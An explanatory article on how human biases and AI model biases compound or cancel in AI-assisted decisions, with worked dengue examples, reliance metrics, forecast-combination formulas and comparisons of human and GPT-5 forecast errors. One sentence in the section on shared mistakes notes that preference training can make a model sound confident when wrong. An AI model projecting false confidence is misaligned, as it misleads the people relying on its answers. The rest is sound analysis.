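# How human and model biases compound or cancel in AI-assisted decisions

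## What it means for two biases to compound or cancel

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model (the adviser) makes a recommendation and a person decides. Doctors read scans with a model's finding beside the image, banks look at a model's estimate of credit risk before they lend, and some judges consult a computed risk score before they pass sentence. The unaided judgement is what the person would have decided without the model, and the joint decision is what the person decides after seeing its recommendation. Both can err in a consistent direction, people because of habits of mind that psychologists have studied for half a century, and models because of slanted training data. The subject here is what happens to the joint decision when both are biased.

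In an invented case, a person reviews the records of 100 feverish patients, five of whom have dengue, and estimates that 12 have it. The symptoms fit, and the person gives too little weight to how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this base rate neglect, and professionals are prone to it too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard example, in which a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Because only 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Some physicians put that figure at 80%.

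Now the person gets a screening tool trained on records from a dengue outbreak. It flags 20 of the 100 patients, and after seeing its output the person settles on 16, which raises the overcount from 7 to 11. This is compounding, where the joint decision is more biased than the unaided judgement. Suppose instead that the tool's training records came from clinics that hardly ever tested for dengue. It flags one patient, and the person comes down from 12 to 7, an overcount of 2. The joint decision is now less biased than the unaided judgement, which is called cancellation, because the advice was lower than the person's own count. An unbiased tool that flagged exactly five patients would also produce cancellation if it brought the person down to, say, 8.

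Opposite errors don't always cancel. If the correct answer is 5, someone who would say 7 unaided but moves nearly all the way to a tool's answer of 0 ends at 1, so their error grows from 2 to 4. Someone who would say 12 unaided and ignores the tool stays at 12, whichever way the tool errs.

Researchers call the interaction of human and AI biases "compound human-AI bias". *Beyond Isolation*, a position paper (Von Felten, 2025), argues for studying the two through their interaction instead of separately. Von Felten and colleagues prefer the term to "bias amplification" because they think biases may interact in other ways than by amplifying each other. The term therefore covers both the undercounting tool and the outbreak tool, even though in ordinary speech things that compound get worse. Below, "compounding" on its own keeps that ordinary meaning.

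### Bias, noise and the habits behind them

A bias is a systematic error that keeps its direction when averaged over many cases, whereas noise is scatter that averages out. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist told Nesterak that bias is the average of error and noise is its variability. He had been struck by how much insurance underwriters differed when they judged exactly the same thing. The extract from the book *Noise* in Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates the distinction with a shooting range. One team's shots land close together but off the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots land all around the bull's-eye, and nobody can predict where the next one will land.

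Determining whether bias or random error is behind wrong diagnoses takes many cases and a record of the direction of each error. Advice can also affect one without the other. A tool might make a person's errors vary less from one patient to the next, and so make their answers right more often, while leaving their average error unchanged.

Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value seen first. In a classic experiment from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Subjects who saw a 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and those who saw a 65 gave 45. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The wheel's number carried no information about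 the answer, so any movement towards it was a mistake. An AI model's output usually does carry information, so moving towards it may be sensible, and a person anchors on it only when they move further than the information justifies.

People also anchor on their own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw it in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had anchored on the result of their first few multiplications. A person who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the adviser's may anchor on their own diagnosis in the same way.

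Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out, give more weight to, or more readily accept evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. A person who suspects dengue asks about recent travel but forgets to ask whether anyone else in the house has a cold. The same person accepts a tool's diagnosis of dengue but rechecks the symptoms for a mistake if the tool suggests influenza.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put anchoring and confirmation bias into a single formula. A person choosing between two answers combines three things: the prior odds, the evidence in the case, and the AI output. For dengue against no dengue,

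final odds = (evidence)^α × (AI output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

and the person picks dengue if the result is above 1. For a rational decision-maker all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the AI is a β above 1, confirmation bias a γ above 1.

Some invented numbers show how each bias can flip a decision. In both examples the symptoms are uninformative, so their factor is 1. In the first, the prior odds of dengue are 1 to 4, and the tool returns "dengue" three times as often for patients who have it as for patients who don't. The rational odds are 3/4, so the answer is no dengue. With β at 2, the tool's factor grows from 3 to 9, the odds become 9/4, and the person diagnoses dengue. In the second example, which shows confirmation bias, the person favours dengue at 4 to 1 and the tool returns "no dengue", which counts 6 to 1 against it. The rational odds are 4/6, so the answer is again no dengue.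 With γ at 2, the prior odds grow from 4 to 16, the final odds become 16/6, and the person still diagnoses dengue.

The formula is a simplification because its exponent, β, is fixed. To describe a person who readily accepts "dengue" but questions "influenza", β would have to change with the tool's answer. This one-sided confirmation bias matters most for whether biases compound or cancel. A person who already leans towards dengue accepts the outbreak tool's advice and resists the undercounting tool's, which makes compounding more likely, other things equal.

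Automation bias is deferring to a machine's output without checking it. For example, a person sees "dengue" on the screen and enters it without reading the symptoms. Rastogi and colleagues describe this as over-reliance that comes from blind trust in automation, and they treat anchoring as a separate mechanism with separate remedies. An anchored person works on the case but stops adjusting too soon. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, more time per decision reduced anchoring. It is less clear that more time would help someone who never looked at the case.

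### Compounding compared with what?

In the dengue example, the person started at 12, the outbreak tool flagged 20, and the joint decision was 16. The biases compounded relative to the person's unaided judgement. To make that comparison, a researcher needs unaided judgements on the same cases, either from the same person before the advice arrives or from a control group that never gets any.

A stronger claim is that the joint decision is more biased than either the human or the model alone. Here the joint decision would have to exceed 20, so 16 fails and 23 would pass. Testing this claim also requires scoring the model's own output on the same patients, without human overrides. People who settle between their own view and the model's can never support the stronger claim, however biased both are.

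Compounding can also mean that the joint decision becomes more biased with repeated use. To detect this, a researcher has to measure people's decisions repeatedly over many cases, not just once before and once after. The study also needs a comparison group that works through the same number of cases with an accurate tool or no tool, because people tire and learn even without a biased tool.

Repeated use also distorts the baseline. Suppose that after some weeks with the outbreak tool, a person's first judgement, made before the tool shows anything, has risen from 12 to 17, and their final judgement is 18. Comparing the first and final judgements would show a rise of 1, but comparing the final judgement with that of people who never used the tool, and who still say 12, would show a rise of 6. In their disease-screening experiment, von Felten and colleagues noticed after registering their plan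 that repeated contact with the tool could shift people's first judgements, so they added the trial number to the analysis to track this.

Studies also commonly compare people who have a biased tool with people who have an accurate one. This design isolates the effect of the tool's bias, but it can't show that the biased tool left anyone worse off than having no tool. Deciding whether to stop using the tool requires a comparison group that gets no advice.

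### Measuring reliance in two steps

Most experiments measure the unaided judgement by asking participants to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Psychologists who study advice between people call this arrangement the judge-advisor system, and it has become the norm in studies of AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 used this design.

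When a decision has two possible answers, the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final judgement can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) keep the four in which the first judgement and the advice differ. A person who was right at first shows correct self-reliance by rejecting the wrong advice and over-reliance by following it. Their example of over-reliance is a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer without the AI but misses it because of the AI. A person who was wrong at first shows correct reliance on the AI by following the correct advice and incorrect self-reliance by rejecting it.

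Here is an invented record of 200 patients, each of whom a person judged twice as "dengue" or "not dengue".

| First judgement | Advice | Patients | Final judgement right | Final judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 (correct reliance on the AI) | 16 (incorrect self-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 21 (correct self-reliance) | 9 (over-reliance) |
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 0 |
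| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

When the person's first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, the person took the advice in 24 of 40 cases. This share, called relative AI-reliance, is 0.60. When the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, the person kept that judgement in 21 of 30 cases. This share, called relative self-reliance, is 0.70. A perfect score is 1 on both.

The two ratios have to be read together. Someone who switches to the advice in a random 30% of disagreements will have a relative AI-reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.70, and in general the two ratios add up to 1 for a person who can't tell good advice from bad. The person in the table scores 1.30, which shows some discernment. In the control group of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with relative AI-reliance at 29.59% and relative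 self-reliance at 71.87%. These add up to about 1.01, because participants switched in about 30% of disagreements when the advice was right and in about 28% when it was wrong. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although the paper takes the second ratio as a sign that they could. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a related formal distinction between the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell the signals apart.

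The 130 patients for whom the person's first answer matched the tool's are dropped because their records don't show how much the person relied on the tool. If both answers are "dengue" and the final answer is "dengue", the person may have relied entirely on the tool or ignored it. If the person instead abandons an answer that the tool's output has just supported, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

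Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that use an older, broader definition, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake alone. Under that definition, the over-reliance rate in the table is 29 out of 50, or 58%. Under the narrower definition, it is 9 out of 30, or 30%. The narrower definition suits questions about bias better because it counts only the errors that the adviser caused, and "over-reliance" has that meaning from here on.

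The discarded cases matter for bias even though they can't be used to measure reliance. When a person and a tool both overcount dengue, they make many of the same errors, and these fall in the bottom row of the table, which neither ratio includes. Agreement may also have an effect in these cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced scrutiny of its reasoning. Confidence ratings before and after the advice can detect some of this effect when the answers don't change.

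The ratios also don't show the direction of the errors. The person in the table was right about 140 patients at first and 155 at the end, and the tool alone was right about 150, so the joint decisions were more accurate than either alone. Suppose that the 60 initial errors were 30 false alarms and 30 missed cases of dengue, which is no bias on average. Suppose too that all 24 corrections were of missed cases and all nine new errors were false alarms, as one would expect from a tool that leans towards dengue. The final record would then have 39 false alarms and six missed cases, so the person's decisions would have become more accurate but also biased towards dengue, with 33 more diagnoses than actual cases.

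### What each kind of evidence can establish

Comparing human and model errors item by item, with no advice given, can show whether the two err on the same cases and in the same direction, and so how much room there is for cancellation. It can't show what people do with advice. Experiments that randomly assign people to biased, early, agreeing or well-argued advice can show this, though of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Only experiments that remove the adviser can show whether people carry its bias into their own judgements. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings as a way to reduce this effect. Studies of professionals test whether laboratory effects survive training and real stakes, but often with a weaker comparison group. Pooled results give the average effect of advice over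 many tasks, but mostly as accuracy, which rose in the case of the 200 patients while the bias grew.

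## The arithmetic of combining two biased judgements

When the person in the dengue example saw the outbreak tool's count of 20, they moved from 12 to 16, which is half the distance. The weight on advice, w, is the fraction of the distance from the first judgement to the advice that a person covers, so here it was 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it outright has a weight of 1. The joint decision is then a weighted average:

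joint decision = (1 − w) × first judgement + w × advice

Its bias is the same average of the two biases:

joint bias = (1 − w) × person's bias + w × model's bias

If the weight is the same in every case and between 0 and 1, the joint bias lies between the person's bias and the tool's. In the dengue example, it lies between the person's overcount of 7 and the tool's overcount of 15. If both overcount by 5, the joint overcount is 5 whatever the weight. A joint decision that is more biased than either party's must therefore have another cause. For example, the weight might change with the advice, or the person might count the same evidence twice.

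The formula also shows how much weight a tool can be given before it makes the decision worse, when the person and the tool err in opposite directions. Suppose the correct answer is 5, the person would say 7, and the tool returns 0. Their biases are +2 and −5, and giving the tool a weight of 2/7, or about 0.29, cancels them exactly. The joint decision is less biased than the person's own judgement until the weight reaches twice that, about 0.57. Above that, the person would have done better without the tool. Moving the decision from 7 to 1 takes a weight of 0.86.

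### Averaging reduces noise but not shared bias

Suppose now that the person and the tool each estimate the number of dengue cases in many districts. Each has a bias of +5, and around that bias each one's errors scatter with a standard deviation of 10. How much of the scatter averaging removes depends on the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the two sets of errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. With σ_H for the person's standard deviation and σ_A for the model's, the variance of the joint decision's error is

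(1 − w)²σ_H² + w²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Hσ_A

At a weight of 0.5, this gives the figures below. The last column is the root mean squared error, which combines scatter and bias into one typical error.

| Judgement | Standard deviation | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Joint, ρ = 0 | 7.1 | 5 | 8.7 |
| Joint, ρ = 0.5 | 8.7 | 5 | 10.0 |
| Joint, ρ = 0.9 | 9.7 | 5 | 11.0 |

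The joint decision is more accurate than the person alone in every row, and its bias never moves.

Adding more advisers doesn't solve this. *DICE* (2021), a paper on groups of neural networks, gives the mean squared error of an equal average of M judges as the squared bias, plus the average variance divided by M, plus the average covariance times (1 − 1/M). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If the person consults nine such tools instead of one, and every pair of the ten judges has an error correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average falls to 7.4. With a thousand judges it would still be about 7.1, and the bias would still be 5.

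*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a shared bias in combined forecasts of electricity demand for seven European zones. Grid operators publish a provisional demand figure quickly and a settled one later. The combination improved on the operators' own forecast of the settled figures in all seven zones when the forecasters learned from settled figures, but in only four when they learned from provisional ones. The provisional data had given the forecasters the same error, and no set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 could remove it. These were all statistical forecasters, but the same arithmetic applies when a doctor and an AI tool have learned from the same hospital records.

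### The best weight, and when advice adds nothing

For two unbiased judges, the best weight is the one that makes the variance smallest. Setting the derivative of the variance with respect to w to zero gives

best w = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

Bates and Granger published this result for pairs of forecasts in 1969, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts. The table applies it to a person with a standard deviation of 8 and a model with a standard deviation of 10.

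| Error correlation | Best weight on advice | Standard deviation at the best weight | Standard deviation at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

At a correlation of 0.8 the advice adds nothing, because the top of the fraction, 8² − 0.8 × 8 × 10, is zero. When the person is 8 too high, the tool's error averages 0.8 × 10/8 times the person's, so the tool is also 8 too high on average. Whether it comes out above or below the person then carries no information about the person's error, and someone who averages the two judgements only adds the tool's scatter to their own.

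At a correlation of 0.9, the best weight is negative. When the person is 8 too high, the tool averages 9 too high, so advice above the person's estimate suggests that the person should lower it. In general, the best weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) found in *Too similar to combine?* that negative weights arise when forecasts are highly correlated and about equally noisy. A doctor is unlikely to move away from a tool's advice because it agrees with them too closely, so in practice a negative best weight means that the doctor should ignore the tool.

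Even statisticians have trouble finding the best weight, because they have to estimate it from past errors. The variance of the estimate grows with 1/(1 − ρ²), so it is about four times as large at a correlation ρ of 0.9 as at 0.5. An equal average frequently beats estimated "optimal" weights, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues try to explain why in *The forecast combination puzzle*. A person who decides intuitively how much weight to give a tool's advice is estimating the same weight with less data.

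All of this assumes that neither judge is biased. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Bates and Granger first check each set of forecasts for bias and correct any they find, then calculate the weights. People who use an AI tool seldom have the records to do that. If the biases remain, each variance in the formula becomes a variance plus a squared bias, and the covariance gains the product of the two biases.

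A shared bias then has no effect on the best weight. If both judges are 5 too high, the 5 drops out of the difference between them, and only that difference determines how far the person should move toward the tool's estimate. For the same reason, a person can't discover a shared bias by comparing their estimates with the tool's, however many they compare. Opposite biases have a large effect. If the standard deviations stay at 8 and 10 and the correlation at 0.8, where the advice was useless, but the person has a bias of +10 and the tool a bias of −10, the best weight rises from 0 to 0.46. Using that weight reduces the person's typical error from 12.8 to 8.5.

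### Weights that depend on the advice

If the person has a bias of +10 and the tool has a bias of −10, giving the tool's advice a weight of 0.5 produces a joint bias of 0. If one-sided confirmation bias leads the person to give advice a weight of only 0.2 when it disagrees with them, the joint bias is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6, so most of the cancellation is lost. If the tool also had a bias of +10, the joint bias would be +10 at any weight.

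Discounting advice that disagrees with one's own judgement can also compound a person's bias when the tool has none. Suppose the person is always 10 too high, and the tool is 20 too high in half the cases and 20 too low in the other half, so its average bias is zero. If the person always gives the tool's advice a weight of 0.5, the joint decision is 15 too high in the first half and 5 too low in the second, for a bias of +5. If the person instead gives the high advice a weight of 0.8 and the low advice 0.2, the joint decision is 18 too high in the first half and 4 too high in the second, for a bias of +11, which is more than the person's own +10.

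Each of these decisions still lies between the person's estimate and the advice. The average over cases can nevertheless lie outside the two biases because the weight varies with the direction of the advice. In full,

joint bias = person's bias + average weight × (model's bias − person's bias) + covariance between the weight and (advice − first judgement)

In the example, this comes to 10 − 5 + 6 = 11. The last term is zero when the weight is fixed, so a simple average obeys the bound.

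This can happen even if the person isn't stubborn. They might give less weight to any advice far from their own estimate, whether it is higher or lower, which seems sensible because outliers are often mistakes. Since this person starts 10 too high, the low advice is 30 away from their estimate and the high advice is only 10 away, so discounting by distance produces the unequal weights in the example. Whether people actually discount advice that disagrees with them is a question for experiments.

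### Counting the same evidence twice

People who take agreement as confirmation can also reach a final estimate more extreme than either judgement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag from either, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After both flag the same patient, it is 83.1%, provided that the doctor and the AI drew on different evidence.

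Suppose instead that the doctor and the AI both reacted to the same shadow on the same X-ray, so that the second flag always comes with the first. The probability of illness then stays at 6.5%, the same as after either flag alone. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent still arrives at 83.1%, and would expect 83 of 100 such patients to be ill when only six or seven are. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

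Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice into the value its new information would have if the person used it perfectly and a penalty for using it imperfectly. The person ends up worse off when the penalty exceeds this value. They measure how much of the information is new with an overlap coefficient, which is the share of the AI's cues (pieces of evidence) that the person already has.

In an invented case of their model, a quantity varies from patient to patient with a variance of 1, and each cue equals the true value plus independent noise with a variance of 10. The person has 40 cues and a mean squared error of 0.200. The tool has 20 cues, of which the person already has 18, so the overlap is 0.9. Perfect use of the tool would lower the error to 0.199. A person who treats the tool's output as independent counts the 18 shared cues twice, which raises the error to 0.216. If only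 four cues were shared, a person who made the same mistake would have an error of 0.159. In this model, double counting can leave the person worse off only when the overlap is above one half, and even then a tool with enough cues can make up for it.

The person in the model knows exactly how reliable they and the tool are, and their only mistake is to treat the two as independent. The model also assumes the cues are unbiased. If the shared cues were skewed, for instance because a laboratory's test read high, the person would count the skew twice as well.

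### The ceiling for right-or-wrong answers

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes that the variance formula holds only for weighted sums. Answers such as "dengue" and "influenza" can't be averaged, so they need different arithmetic. Choosing between the person's answer and the tool's can help only when the two differ and one is right. The accuracy of the final choice therefore can't exceed the share of cases that the person or the tool gets right, which is 1 minus the share that both get wrong.

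The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, here whether the person is wrong and whether the tool is wrong. If the person is right with probability p_H and wrong with probability q_H, and the tool with p_A and q_A, then

share both wrong = q_H × q_A + φ × √(p_H × q_H × p_A × q_A)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess. For two judges who are each right 65% of the time, the first term is 0.35², or 12.25%, and the square root is 22.75%.

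| φ | Both right | They differ | Both wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.25% | 45.50% | 12.25% | 87.75% |
| 0.4 | 51.35% | 27.30% | 21.35% | 78.65% |
| 0.6 | 55.90% | 18.20% | 25.90% | 74.10% |

So the ceiling falls from about 88% to 79% and then 74% as the errors become more alike, though neither judge has become less accurate. Agreement also becomes more common but gives the person less reason for reassurance, because with two possible answers, judges who are both wrong always agree. When the errors are independent, the judges agree in 55% of cases and are wrong in 22% of those, compared with 35% of all cases for one judge alone. At a φ of 0.6, they agree in 82% of cases and are wrong in 32% of those.

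In the record of 200 patients, the person misjudged 60 and the tool misjudged 50, including 20 that both misjudged. That gives a φ of 0.13 and an accuracy ceiling of 90%. The person finished at 77.5% because they picked the right answer in only 45 of the 70 disagreements. This was still better than either party alone, which researchers call complementarity. If two judges are equally accurate, settling every disagreement by coin toss gives no gain, so any gain depends on the person telling who is right more often than chance would.

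The ceiling applies only to choosing between two answers, and someone who combines the underlying evidence can sometimes exceed it. In the rare-disease example with separate evidence, a doctor and an AI with one flag each would both conclude "probably healthy", because one flag puts the chance of disease at only 6.5%. Together, the two flags make disease likely, so someone who combined them could correctly diagnose a patient whom the doctor and the AI had each judged healthy.

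### Choosing by confidence

When a person and a model disagree, their confidence is the obvious guide to who is right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for a team to outperform its members. The members must make different errors, and their confidence must be calibrated, meaning that each is right more often when more confident.

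Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested how useful confidence is for combining human and model judgements. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition models classified the same 4,800 pictures. The people never saw the models' answers. A statistical model combined the human and model answers after learning from pictures with known labels how much weight to give each. The experiment therefore measures how much useful information the two sets of answers contain, but not how much of it a person would use.

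Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlation between the two parties' underlying confidence scores, given the true label, rather than φ. It was around 0.4 between a person and a model, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. Because of this lower correlation, even a model that was less accurate than the person could be a better second opinion than another person, though AlexNet, the weakest of the five models, was sometimes too inaccurate. Confidence helped most on difficult pictures. At the highest level of distortion, combining the answers alone gave an accuracy of 63.6%, and adding both parties' confidence and a correction for errors on particular categories raised it to 74.8%.

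Steyvers and colleagues also derived when a person and a model together beat both a pair of people and a pair of models, which is harder than beating one person and one model. The person and the model must be close in accuracy. The allowed gap is fairly narrow, and although it widens as their correlation falls, it remains limited even at a correlation of zero. Raising the correlation lowers their joint accuracy as long as the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker party's ability to the stronger's. If that ratio is 0.8, the weaker party's contribution falls to zero as the correlation approaches 0.8, just as the tool's did in the weighted average. The derivation assumes normally distributed scores and treats people as interchangeable. The image models are several generations old, so the estimated correlations may not apply to current ones.

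The statistical model had a record of how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth, which most users lack. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit on what can be guaranteed without one. They assume that each party states a probability and is perfectly calibrated, so that 80% of the patients to whom the person gives an 80% chance of dengue have it. A fixed rule turns the stated probabilities into a yes or a no and is judged only by its share of correct answers. They show that any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

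Their proof builds cases in which a given rule fails. A version with 34 patients illustrates this for the rule of averaging the two probabilities and diagnosing dengue when the average is above 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Person's probability | Tool's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No dengue | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | Dengue | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | Dengue | 100% | 40% | 70% |
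| 3 | No dengue | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | Dengue | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | Dengue | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The person and the tool are both calibrated. The person gives 80% to 15 patients, of whom 12 have dengue, and 40% to five, of whom two have it. The tool's figures are the same, but the five patients it gives 40% are different ones. Alone, each misdiagnoses five patients. The averaging rule misdiagnoses all six patients without dengue, and so does following whichever of the two is more confident.

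Of all the patients to whom the person gives an 80% chance of dengue, 80% have it, but none of the three to whom the tool gives 40% do. Calibration alone doesn't show how often patients with that combination have dengue. Someone with a record of past combinations would learn that an 80/40 split means no dengue, and would make no errors in this example. The theorem covers only rules fixed without such a record, so it doesn't contradict Steyvers and colleagues.

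It also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues point out that if the score is the squared error of the stated probability, averaging can never do worse than the worse party. In the 34 patients, the total squared error is 3.60 for each party alone and 2.76 for the average, even though the average leads to one more misdiagnosis.

### When the user doesn't know how good the model is

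Users can often easily compare a model's judgements with their own, but not with the truth. A scientist can get a model's forecasts for a thousand experiments in an afternoon, while running the experiments might take years. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a user can be sure of doing better with the model than alone.

In their main model, the truth, the person's signal and the AI's output are all normally distributed, and errors average zero. The person's signal is scaled so that it is already the best prediction the person could make alone. The user then adds some multiple, b, of the AI's output to it. They know every variance and covariance except the one between the AI's output and the truth, for which they have only a minimum. Because the covariance between the two parties' errors depends on that unknown quantity, the user knows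 only its worst case. Byun and Wilder prove that some positive b is guaranteed to lower the mean squared error if and only if

worst-case error covariance < minimum covariance of AI and truth × Var(human signal given truth) / Var(human signal)

Suppose the truth has a variance of 1 and the human signal has a variance of 0.5. With Byun and Wilder's scaling, the variance of the human signal given the truth is 0.5 − 0.5²/1 = 0.25, so the ratio is one half. If the user is sure that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the error covariance must be below 0.2.

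The guaranteed gain is the square of how far the worst-case error covariance falls below that limit, divided by the variance of the AI's output. Suppose that variance is 1, the limit is 0.2, and the person alone has a mean squared error of 0.5. If the worst-case covariance is 0, the error is guaranteed to fall by at least 0.04, or 8%. At 0.1 the guaranteed gain is 0.01, or 2%, and at 0.2 it is zero. If the person's judgements are noisier, the limit is higher and there is more to gain. Negatively correlated errors always satisfy the condition, but human and AI errors were positively correlated in the two sets of forecasts that Byun and Wilder examined.

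Their proof also yields a simpler version of the condition. Under their assumptions, the condition holds exactly when the AI's minimum covariance with the truth exceeds its covariance with the person's own signal. The user can measure the covariance with their own signal without running an experiment, and in the example it must be below 0.4. A model that follows the user's opinions more closely than it is guaranteed to follow the truth offers no guaranteed gain, however good it actually is.

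The problem is much easier when the user knows the AI's covariance with the truth, because any difference between that and its covariance with the person's signal can then be used to reduce error. Suppose the AI's covariance with the person's signal is 0.45. A user who knows only that its covariance with the truth is at least 0.4 has no safe way to use the AI's output, but one who knows the figure is 0.6 can add 0.15 times the output and lower the error by 0.0225. If the true figure were instead 0.4, the same rule would raise the error by 0.0375.

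Byun and Wilder's guarantee covers only noise, because they assume that errors average zero. In the case with a guaranteed gain of 0.04, the user adds 0.2 times the AI's output. If that output were 1 too high on average, the joint prediction would be 0.2 too high on average, and the square of that bias, 0.04, would offset the whole guaranteed gain. But if the user's own predictions were 0.2 too low on average, the two biases would cancel.

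## Do people and models make the same mistakes?

A model's advice can correct a person only where the two make different mistakes, and there are good reasons to expect them to make the same ones. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model trained on the notes of doctors who overdiagnose dengue will probably overdiagnose it too. Labels pass on errors in the same way. If radiologists habitually miss a faint kind of fracture, they will label the scans that show it "normal", and a model that learns their labels perfectly will miss it as well. After a chat model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. If those people like confident answers, the model learns to sound confident even when it is wrong.

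There are also reasons to expect people and models to make different mistakes. A doctor can see how a patient walks into the room, whereas a model may have only the written record. A person who reads a long file forgets much of it, while a language model can draw on any part of the text it was given. Developers also train many recent models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This training doesn't reward a model for copying common human mistakes.

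A person's errors and a model's can match in one respect and differ in another. For example, both might overcount dengue cases but misdiagnose different patients. Averaging their counts would not remove the overcount, but comparing their diagnoses patient by patient would reveal many of the errors.

### Forecasts by people and GPT-5

Byun and Wilder compared human and model errors in two sets of forecasts. The first comes from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and contains 7,383 forecasts by human experts on 181 questions. GPT-5 gave probabilities for the same questions. The second covers 43 survey experiments in social science from 2016 to 2022. People had forecast the size of their effects, and GPT-5-mini did the same. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the experiments.

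They also tried prompts meant to make the models err differently from people. In one, they told the model to estimate the human error and offset it. In another, they told it to reason differently from its own first attempt. In a contrarian prompt, they asked for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

| Prompt | ForecastBench (GPT-5): error correlation | Model's mean squared error | Experiments (GPT-5-mini): error correlation | Model's mean squared error |
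|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.216 | 0.0285 |
| Offset the human error | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.175 | 0.0230 |
| Reason differently | 0.966 | 0.461 | 0.213 | 0.0185 |
| Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | −0.338 | 0.0351 |

The figure of 0.96 may be very weak evidence that GPT-5 and the experts misjudged the same questions. The paper's appendix lists the prompts and the sources of the forecasts but gives no formula for the errors. If each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, then chance in how the event turned out affects both errors.

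A person and a model can have highly correlated forecast errors without making the same mistakes, because chance affects both errors equally. Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 30%, and the person and the model each misjudge this chance by about 10 percentage points, independently of each other. When an event happens, both forecasts are about 70 points too low, and when it doesn't, both are about 30 points too high. The outcome adds a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to both errors, and each forecaster's own misjudgement adds only 0.01, so the errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95. Averaging the two forecasts can't remove this shared luck, which limits how much the person and the model can gain by working together.

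The size of the errors is a second reason for doubt. The experts' mean squared error on ForecastBench was 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that someone would score by answering "50%" to every question. GPT-5 did nearly as badly with the ordinary prompt, and the contrarian prompt halved its error even though it asked for a bad forecast.

We would expect that if yes and no had been swapped somewhere in the data. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.01, or 0.81 if the event is recorded as a "no". Byun and Wilder report no such swap, and there may be another explanation. But until someone recomputes the errors, 0.96 is a poor guide to how often people and GPT-5 make the same mistake.

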